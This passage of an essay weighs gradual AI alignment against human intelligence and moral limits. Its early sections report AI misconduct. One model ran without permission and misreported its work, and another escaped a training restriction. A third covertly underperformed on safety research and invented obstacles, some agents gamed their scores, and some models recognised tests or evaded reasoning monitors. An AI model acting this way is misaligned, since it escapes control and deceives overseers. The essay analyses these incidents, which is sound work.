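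Believers in gradual correction reply that there will be no single launch, because each model will be somewhat more capable than the last. They add that if models tend to develop bad aims, some will show it clumsily while still weak. There are recent examples. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 because tests had found it carrying on without permission and misreporting what it had done. In September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

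People survived that failure easily because the model did little once it got out, but the delay would matter with a stronger model. A system working at 100 times human speed, the top of the range Amodei gives for powerful AI, would do more than ten days of round-the-clock human work in two and a half hours. Rolling the AI back if something went wrong, as one reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post suggested, would restore the program, but it would not retrieve copies the program had sent elsewhere or undo anything it had done in the world.

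People can survive a first failure if the machine is still too weak to do lasting harm, or if they notice the failure and stop the machine in time. Gradual correction works as long as these failures teach developers how to prevent the ones nobody would survive. Lessons about metal fatigue carry over from small aircraft to large ones because it acts the same way in both, but lessons from weak machines may not carry over to powerful ones, because a machine's reasons for obeying may no longer hold once it is more powerful.

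### A fault in the tool for finding faults

OpenAI has shown that developers can fix a fault they have learned to measure. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, while the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, never did so in the test.

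In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. The company's researchers had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. To test this, they gave it pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documents, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and about 16% in the other. Sol showed essentially no gap.

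Refusals explain little of this gap. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, the gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed every case in which Astra openly refused or wrote in its reasoning that it would hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed cases whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. During reinforcement learning, the gap had grown from almost nothing. OpenAI found one automatic grader that tended to favour quiet underperformance, but could not establish that this grader caused the gap.

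Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Soares, who thinks this kind of surprise shows that developers have no idea what is going on inside their systems and that it is time to back off. Marcus Williams suggests that the model finds some of these tasks sketchy but does not want to refuse them. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" agrees that the behaviour is a form of misalignment but doubts that it is malicious. The milder reading fits the evidence better. Many of the tasks involved work such as training models to evade monitoring, which a cautious system might well avoid, and telling Astra to be careful made the performance gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no sign in the model's reasoning that it was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan.

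This case is evidence about what the makers of such machines can do. The model was not seeking power, and its behavior is not direct evidence of what a superintelligence would want. OpenAI was trying to produce a careful model, got a secretive one, and cannot fully explain why. Its monitors mostly missed the problem. People noticed it because they were using the model every day, and in one case because another model quickly finished a project on which Astra had been stuck for days. This is an example of gradual correction, but it relied on having another system that could do the job properly. If the strongest machine in the world quietly did worse than it could, nobody would have a better one to compare it with.

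### Machines that repair machines

People who doubt that humans are clever enough to align a superintelligence often hope that AI will help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a simple version of this idea on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time, and shared their results.

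The best methods reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each one, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

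In a gradual approach, each machine would help make a slightly stronger one safe. A smaller trial came closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, not far below the released model's 72% after Anthropic's full training. If each generation could do this for the next, humans would never have to align a superintelligence directly.

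But the agents succeeded because they had a score to improve. A superintelligence that was hiding its aims would score well, so searching for higher scores would not reveal them. Even training against a single test did not improve results on other tests. Chen and colleagues say that some failures have no test because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. They also warn that failures that appear only over days of work will be slow to study, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

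The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these cases and none became a final method, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Judging what nobody can score

Choosing which safety research to do is harder to automate, because no test can immediately show whether a project was worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between two research proposals at a time and compared their answers with those of experienced safety researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with them 77% of the time.

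With so few pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tries, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on other tasks has not yet brought clear progress on this one. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found a related weakness, a persistent bias toward optimism, in models that judge machine-learning proposals.

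The human researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with one another. It reached 68% after discussion, for judgements they felt strongly confident about, and 77% only when Baig and colleagues kept pairs with clearly different scores. If experts disagree this much about which safety research is promising, the benchmark measures agreement with a profession that may itself be wrong. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could judge such research well, though it suggests that people would have trouble knowing if one did.

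Gradualists can fairly answer that judgement might improve with better training, as other abilities have, and that Fable 5 already reached 69% on pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. They can also point out that developers have greatly improved some measured behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

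Such scores are becoming harder to interpret. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's newest model in a situation where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that this was a test of behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one test. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some of them. Gradual correction depends on people seeing how a system behaves when it doesn't know they are watching, and that is getting harder as the systems improve. Neither finding, however, shows that the models have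 hidden aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather increase the intelligence of the people building the machines. As early as 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, though he thought humanity was not attentive enough to support it. The book recommends this as a better route than racing ahead with people as they are. The plan resembles Pearce's, but its first purpose is to produce people who could solve alignment. It assumes that alignment researchers are held back by a lack of intelligence, rather than a lack of time, money or companies willing to wait for them.

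## Whether human intelligence is what holds progress back

People who blame human intelligence for slow progress may mean that humans can never understand some truths. They may also mean only that discoveries take more and more effort, or that suffering persists because nobody has thought of a remedy. Each of these claims could be true without the others. Humans might be able to understand everything that matters but discover it too slowly, and much suffering could remain even after people had found remedies, if nobody delivered them.

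### Truths beyond human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument for permanent limits on human understanding in a 1989 article, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that property. A monkey will never understand what an electron is, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be free of similar gaps.

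His main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. He argues that we know our experiences only through introspection and brains only through observation, so neither method shows us how the two are linked. Inference doesn't help either, he says, because the hidden causes we infer from what we observe are always the same general kind of thing. He concludes that some property of the brain explains consciousness in a natural way, but that we will never be able to conceive of it.

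The step about inference is doubtful. Physicists inferred curved spacetime and quantum states from ordinary observations, and neither resembles anything anyone has seen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys cannot even understand a question about electrons, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over the answers. We may still fail to answer it, but it is hard to tell a permanent limit from a problem that nobody has solved yet.

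If McGinn is right, we may never be sure whether insects or computers suffer, which would seriously hinder abolitionists. People could still relieve pain they already know about. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s without any theory of consciousness, and anaesthetists still have no agreed theory. A smarter machine might explain consciousness, but if humans cannot understand the explanation, we could not check it.

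### The rising cost of discovery

There is much better evidence that discoveries are getting more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) start from a simple equation:

growth = research productivity × research effort.

Growth is the percentage by which something improves each year. For a whole economy, that something is the output it gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Effort is roughly the number of researchers that a year's research spending could hire. If effort rises while growth stays the same, each researcher must be contributing less.

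In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has stayed level or slipped, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues put the decline at about 5.3% a year. At that rate, productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in the same period to keep growth steady.

They found the same pattern in most of the particular fields they examined:

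| Field and period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Cotton yields, seed research and crop protection, 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose about 1.7-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Cancer survival, counting clinical trials, 1975–2006 | 14-fold | Fell 5-fold |
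| Heart disease deaths, counting clinical trials, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |

The size of the fall depends on what counts as research. If all publications about cancer count, not just clinical trials, productivity fell only 1.2-fold. It also rose until the mid-1980s before declining. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial dropped from more than eight to just over one.

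Chips are the most famous case because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yet relative to the progress made, new ideas for chips have become harder to find unusually slowly. Density grew 35% a year while research productivity fell about 7% a year, so each 1% gain in density made the next gain about 0.2% harder. For the whole economy, each 1% gain made the next more than 3% harder. Chip research became so much less productive because companies put so many people to work on it.

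Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They count an idea as something that improves a quantity by a fixed percentage, so in farming, each new idea must add more bushels per acre than the last to count as the same size. Ending suffering does not require exponential growth, because there is only so much suffering to remove. American life expectancy has risen linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years a decade, and people don't consider that a failure for not being exponential.

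In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the interpretation more directly. They tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending have risen, while firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, has fallen. An article in Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may just be harder to sell. Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms can take out more of them for smaller advances, but this evidence makes it less certain that a shortage of ideas caused the slowdown.

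US research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, and a decline in human intelligence does not explain it. Either the remaining problems are harder for brains like ours, or something else has changed. For example, Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing more research merely to protect their market position, and smarter researchers would not change that.

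Even so, humans cannot keep doubling their research effort. If 1% of workers did research and the population stayed constant, doubling that share every 13 years would turn every worker into a researcher in about 86 years. Machines that could do research would remove this ceiling. To see how much they might help, one can use a model that Bloom and colleagues consider broadly consistent with their data:

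growth = *kR* / *T*ᵝ.

Here *R* is research effort, *T* is the level of technology already reached, and *k* is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder, and is about 3.4 for the American economy. Suppose that growth is 1.5% a year and that AI multiplies research effort by ten overnight and keeps it there. Growth would jump to 15%, but it would fall to about 2.5% within ten years because the easier discoveries would already have been made. The decade would still bring about 35 years of ordinary progress, compared with 100 if growth stayed at 15%. Growth would fall less if the number of machines kept rising.

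### What one person can learn

One reason for the rising cost does lie in the limits of individual minds. Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that each new researcher starts out knowing nothing and learns at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, researchers must either study longer, which leaves fewer years for making discoveries, or learn a smaller part of their field and depend on partners. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

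Jones tested this explanation using American patents from 1975 to 1999 and the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people. Among inventors who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about eight months a decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. Inventions that built on a larger number of earlier patents tended to have larger teams and more specialised inventors.

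Yet first-time inventors were about 29 in nearly every field, no matter how much there was to learn. People in deeper fields seem to cope by learning less of the field rather than by studying longer than people in other fields. Cheaper communication might also explain some of the growth in teams.

These trends show how far people can get around the limits of a single brain. A telescope detects what no eye can see, writing preserves more than anyone can remember, and an engineer can use a theorem she could never have proved. One reason Yudkowsky's chimpanzees would never develop a vaccine is that they cannot write down what they learn for the next generation. In 2015 two teams at the CERN laboratory published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have built the detectors alone. The American economy kept growing for decades while each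 researcher contributed less, because people added researchers and divided the work.

But a team may miss a discovery that depends on connecting two specialties if no member knows both. Coordination also gets harder as teams grow, since three people form three pairs who have to understand one another and ten people form 45. Once a model has learned both immunology and materials science, its makers can copy it as often as they can afford to. The burden of knowledge is therefore a better reason than McGinn's argument to want machines as helpers, because copying would remove that limit.

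### Fewer drugs for the money

Drug research has more to do with suffering than research on chips or corn, and its record is worse. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars has fallen about 80-fold, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. It has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a trend researchers call Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

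Approvals have risen since then. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an average of 25 new drugs a year from 2000 to 2010, 34 from 2011 to 2017, and about 50 from 2018 to 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*. The FDA counted 46 approvals in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007.

Costs have not improved in the same way. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion. It finds that efficiency has stabilised but with no lasting turnaround, mainly because too many drugs still fail late in testing. Estimates vary widely depending on what they include. BioWorld cites the consulting firm Deloitte's average of $2.23 billion, up from $2.12 billion in 2023.

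Deloitte also calculates that the industry's expected return on research recovered from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025. Most of that recovery comes from one family of obesity and diabetes drugs, the GLP-1s. Deloitte puts the return without them at 2.9%, down from 3.8% the year before.

More intelligence could make drugs much cheaper to develop. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, and failures account for about 75% of development costs. Better knowledge of a disease would help companies pick better candidates. If the success rate doubled to 20%, a company would pay for four failures per approved drug instead of nine. Assuming every failure costs the same, the total cost of an approved drug would fall by about 42%.

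Even a successful drug would still have to go through trials. Bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years, and *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that cancer trials last 30–40% longer than others, partly because patients need longer treatment. Amodei says intelligence cannot simply remove this kind of waiting.

Factors other than the limits of human intelligence also delayed COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after eleven months spent mostly on testing and manufacture. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID vaccine. The design drew on many years of earlier research, so the few days spent on it understate the thinking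 involved. But Deloitte attributes the industry's speed in the pandemic to flexible regulation, trial plans agreed in advance, and coordinated investment. People already knew how to do these things, and mostly stopped doing them once the emergency had passed.

### What AI added in 2026

AI began to settle famous mathematical problems in 2026. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI has also announced advances on other long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

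OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says these abilities arrived suddenly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he described answers to old questions appearing one after another in a single chat thread after the company upgraded a model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he ties such abilities to how accurately a model predicts text, and says nobody could have known beforehand how accurate a model would have to be for them to emerge. He expects many rapid advances in AI research itself, perhaps as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years.

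The proofs are strong evidence that humans search slowly, since many talented people had worked on these problems for decades without finding them. They are not evidence of cognitive closure, which would mean that humans cannot grasp the solutions at all, as a monkey cannot grasp electrons. People posed the problems, and mathematicians can follow the solutions or have a computer check them line by line. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a proof does not require the laboratory, patients and permission needed to develop a treatment for depression.

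Biology is a harder test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes a general-purpose model that designs new proteins, work that normally requires specialised software. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, including one that some cancers use to evade the immune system, and wrote code to generate small proteins that might attach to them. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates, about 11%, bound to their targets in the laboratory. One target accounted for 18 of the hits and another for only one. The model also redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 resulting versions bound.

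A specialised program supplied the amino-acid sequences for the 322 candidates, and others helped choose which ones to make. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduce their training data. OpenAI has some evidence against this. For one new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The larger limitation is that a protein that binds is only a possible start to a medicine. It may be toxic, break down in the body or do nothing for the disease. AI has made an early step quicker and easier, but ten or more years of work usually still follow.

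AI has also started to do a good deal of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months.

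A 46% success rate would make research about 1.85 times as fast if all tasks took equally long and the agents' work took up none of people's time, since researchers would be left with 54% of their work. In practice, they also have to check the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, and that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such internal data show much weaker abilities on real work than benchmarks had led forecasters to expect. His criticism of the forecasts is fair, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still remarkable.

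Judgement may be improving as well. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate program ran them, and the model drew conclusions and designed more. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model's lead could be small. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' advantage in computing needed has been doubling every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have been doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

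The problems in *TasteVal* were fixed in advance, so models could succeed there and still perform near chance when they had to choose which safety research was worth doing. These findings suggest that machines already exceed experts at some of the thinking in research, while people still make most of the decisions about what to study. The findings also come from research that runs on computers, where a failed experiment may take an afternoon rather than the five years it may take in medicine.

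### Missing remedies and undelivered ones

Some suffering persists because nobody knows how to stop it. In STAR*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression, patients who did not recover could try up to four treatments in turn. In the results published in 2006, about 37% recovered at the first step. Among those who continued, 31% recovered at the second step, but only 14% at the third and 13% at the fourth. Doctors usually call depression treatment-resistant once two drugs have failed, because later treatments are much less likely to work. The trial's investigators estimated that 67% of patients would recover over the four steps if nobody dropped out. A 2023 reanalysis that followed the trial's original plan put the figure at 35%. People whom every existing treatment has failed need someone to think of a new one, and companies must then spend years testing it.

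Researchers from the Global Burden of Disease project estimated that only 9% of people with major depression worldwide received even minimally adequate treatment in 2021. The figure was 27% in high-income countries and 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. If existing treatment works for a third of patients, it helps about 3 in every 100 people with depression. A perfect cure that reached only the same patients would help 9. Existing treatment would help 33 if it reached everyone, and helping nearly everyone would take both a better treatment and better delivery. Some of these people would have recovered anyway, so the true benefits are smaller, but at present better delivery would help more people than a better drug.

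Severe pain at the end of life is a plainer case, because doctors have had morphine for about two hundred years. In 2017 a commission set up by *The Lancet* found that of the 298.5 tonnes of morphine and similar drugs distributed around the world each year, low-income countries received 0.1 tonne. It estimated that closing the global gap in pain relief would cost about $145 million a year if every country could buy morphine at the lowest prices. Restrictive laws and fear of addiction add to the problem. Humans are intelligent enough to solve it, and their motives and institutions have more to do with why they haven't.

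Fighting malaria requires both better delivery of existing remedies and new ones. The World Health Organization estimated that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa, although bed nets, drugs and vaccines can prevent many of these deaths. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides and the parasites to drugs, so better delivery alone would not be enough for long.

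The same division applies to animals. Farmers could give up cages today, but nobody has a safe remedy for the suffering of wild fish or insects. If Pearce is right about how much wild animals suffer, lack of knowledge is a larger part of the problem than it seems from human medicine alone.

New ideas can also make old remedies easier to deliver. For example, a drug that works after one dose needs fewer clinics. More intelligence would help design such a drug, but people would still have to pay for its trials and get it to patients who cannot afford it.

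## Whether human moral failings are what hold progress back

Many dying patients go without morphine because other people do not get it to them, and cleverer chemists would not change that. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2012) think this kind of failure is typical. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of *Unfit for the Future*, they write that rich countries have long had the means to end much of the hunger and disease in poor ones, but not the will to use them fully.

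Persson and Savulescu explain this by a mismatch between our moral habits and our power to do harm. Human concern evolved in small groups, where people knew one another and could harm only those nearby. We care most about family, friends and the near future, and we feel more responsible for harm we cause than for harm we allow. Philosophy Now's *Moral Enhancement*, a short statement of the same argument, adds that we can empathise with only a few people at a time. These habits did limited damage when the worst weapon was a spear, but people with the same habits can now alter the climate or start a nuclear war. Dietrich concluded from such limits that machines should replace us, whereas Persson and Savulescu want to change us.

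Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral teaching can close the gap in time. Engineers start from what earlier engineers wrote down, but most of a person's moral development dies with them. People also fail to act on principles they sincerely accept, just as smokers who know the risks go on smoking. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into drugs and genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017), they argue that we have a duty to develop and use such treatments if they are safe and cost-effective.

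One of their own examples now looks wrong. They thought China would probably have no incentive to switch to clean cars, because few people would buy them before there were places to refuel. By 2024, nearly half of the new cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids. Subsidies and cheaper batteries brought about the switch without people becoming much more concerned for strangers, much as one would expect from Pearce's principle of weak benevolence. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025, so cheap technology has not so far made up for weak motives.

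Treatments to make people more moral barely exist, and Persson and Savulescu admit that moral enhancement "worthy of the name" is practically impossible at present. In a 2005 experiment, one player chose how much money to give another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player chose how much to return. Players who had inhaled oxytocin handed over more. A much larger replication in 2020, co-written by one of the original researchers, found no such effect overall. In another experiment, oxytocin made people more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own race to save a group.

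### The freedom to do wrong

The British bioethicist John Harris favours treatments that would make people cleverer but opposes those meant to make them morally better. Borrowing an image from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he argues that the ability to stand has no moral value without the freedom to fall. If a drug made wrongdoing impossible, nobody would deserve credit for behaving well.

Persson and Savulescu reply that the treatment would only make the rest of us more like the kindest people alive, who are not less free because they find cruelty unthinkable. They also argue that if we are free even though causes fully determine our choices, a treatment would change some of those causes and leave our freedom as it was. If we are instead free because nothing fully determines our choices, they argue, no treatment could fully determine them either. This second argument is doubtful, because if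 freedom depended on some undetermined process in the brain, a drug might suppress that process.

Their better answer about credit comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Imagine a mechanism in your brain that would step in only if you were about to decide to do wrong. You decide to do right for good reasons of your own, and the mechanism never acts. You could not have decided to do wrong, but you still seem to deserve praise.

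Persson and Savulescu imagine a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes people's intentions when they are about to do something gravely immoral. In *Enharrisment*, a later reply to Harris, they agree that the machine would undermine freedom and say it would not count as moral enhancement. But they think it might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being.

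Somebody would have to decide what the God Machine prevents. A US law of 1850 punished people who sheltered escaped slaves. A God Machine that enforced the official morality of that year might have stopped them, which would have made abolition harder. The freedom to do what most people consider wrong has sometimes led to moral improvement. That is a stronger reason to protect this freedom than the praise we get for resisting temptation.

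Harris would rather rely on better reasoning, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that people's growing ability to think abstractly explains much of the fall in violence since 1945. Persson and Savulescu agree that reason helps. If you already sympathise with one group, you can work out that another group differs only in trivial ways, and your sympathy may spread to it. But a traveller guided only by reason and self-interest might decide to rob an injured stranger in the wilderness. In humans too, then, intelligence and goals can vary independently.

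### Concern that does not grow with the numbers

The best-known evidence that people's concern grows little with the size of a problem is a survey about birds. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta how much they would pay for covers on waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl were dying. Some respondents read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. The average amount per bird fell from 4 cents in the first group to less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

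Exxon funded the research while facing claims based on similar surveys over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Richard Carson, an economist who worked on Alaska's side of that dispute, criticized the study in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He points out that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who noticed those shares would have seen three small numbers. A few very large answers also distorted the averages. After trimming the extreme answers, Carson found that people would pay more to save a larger share, though his estimate implies only about $64 for 2% of the birds, compared with $47 for almost none.

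The answers varied so much that the true difference between the smallest and largest groups could plausibly be anywhere from −$21 to +$37. That range allows for a moderate increase but not for anything close to a hundredfold one. A household has only so much to spend, so nobody should expect its answer to rise a hundredfold, but it is troubling that the answers hardly changed at all.

Hypothetical payments are also a crude measure of concern. In Desvousges and colleagues' companion survey about oil spills, 34% of people asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes, but only 3% of those asked to name their own figure gave $1,000 or more.

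Later work supports a weaker claim than the bird survey suggests. *Identifying the scope effect on a meta-analysis of biodiversity valuation studies* (Ojea and Loureiro, 2011) found that people generally offer more money to protect more, although the result depends on how researchers measure the amount protected. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Faria Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. At first, the answers differed clearly only between a small spill and a very large one. They matched spill size more closely once the analysis allowed for respondents' doubts that the prevention would work. Some apparent indifference to scale may therefore be doubt that ambitious measures would succeed.

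Experiments on helping human victims have been less consistent. In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people offered more to save one sick child with a name and a photograph than to save a group of eight. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected how much people offered. Participants no longer favored the one child, but they still offered no more for eight. The drug cost $500,000 in both cases, so each dollar given to the group would have helped eight times as many children. However, participants could offer at most $5, so the most generous had no way to offer more. Gilad Feldman also lists a study in which people gave more help to three adults in need than to one.

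Brain scans suggest that lives and money affect us differently. Imogen Harris (2026), in *University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises*, describes an experiment in which British volunteers read 200 headlines about real threats to life and also risked losing entries in a prize draw. Their brain responses rose with the number of entries at risk but broadly fell as the number of lives at risk rose. A weaker brain response does not prove that someone cares less or would give less. The volunteers' own answers also suggested that any bias towards events at home came partly from worry about their own safety.

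### What people have already changed

Evolution has not fixed human conduct as firmly as it shaped human feeling, since people treat strangers better than they did two centuries ago. About four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with fewer than four in a hundred in 2023. Economic growth and medical knowledge explain much of this decline, and parents want their own children to live whether or not they care about strangers. But foreign taxpayers and donors paid for many of the vaccines and bed nets in the poorest countries, and that help is easy to withdraw. The Gates Foundation estimated that child deaths rose by about 200,000 in 2025, the first increase this century, after rich countries cut their health aid.

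Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization's final campaign against it began in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. The campaign cost only about $300 million, and rich countries saved money afterwards because they no longer had to vaccinate against smallpox, so it required cooperation more than sacrifice.

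The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, mostly for the benefit of people whom British voters would never meet. Every country has since abolished legal slavery, although the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. Britain's laws, arguments and institutions changed between the height of the trade and its abolition while British genes did not, which shows that the same evolved psychology can support very different conduct.

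Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell develop this idea into an alternative to Persson and Savulescu's. In *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and Moral Progress*, a chapter of their 2018 book on the evolution of moral progress, they grant that human moral psychology seems badly equipped for problems such as climate change and genocide, but argue that evolution made it flexible. They think signs of danger such as disease, scarcity and violent rivals make people band together against outsiders, while safety and reliable institutions let people care about outsiders too. A society could then become kinder by becoming safer and richer, without changing anyone's biology.

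This theory fits the history of abolition and human rights fairly well, but it is hard to test because wealth, education and democracy often spread together. It also implies that progress can reverse. Buchanan and Powell warn that the foundations of inclusive morality can weaken before anyone notices, and Persson and Savulescu cite the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as evidence that hostility to outsiders remains. The two pairs disagree about whether human biology has to change, but both accounts imply that a disaster could undo the moral gains of safe societies.

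### Farmed animals

Safety and wealth have done much less for farmed animals. According to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. That is about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has grown less than threefold. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that farms also killed 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019. Many people who buy meat or fish every week would never hurt an animal themselves.

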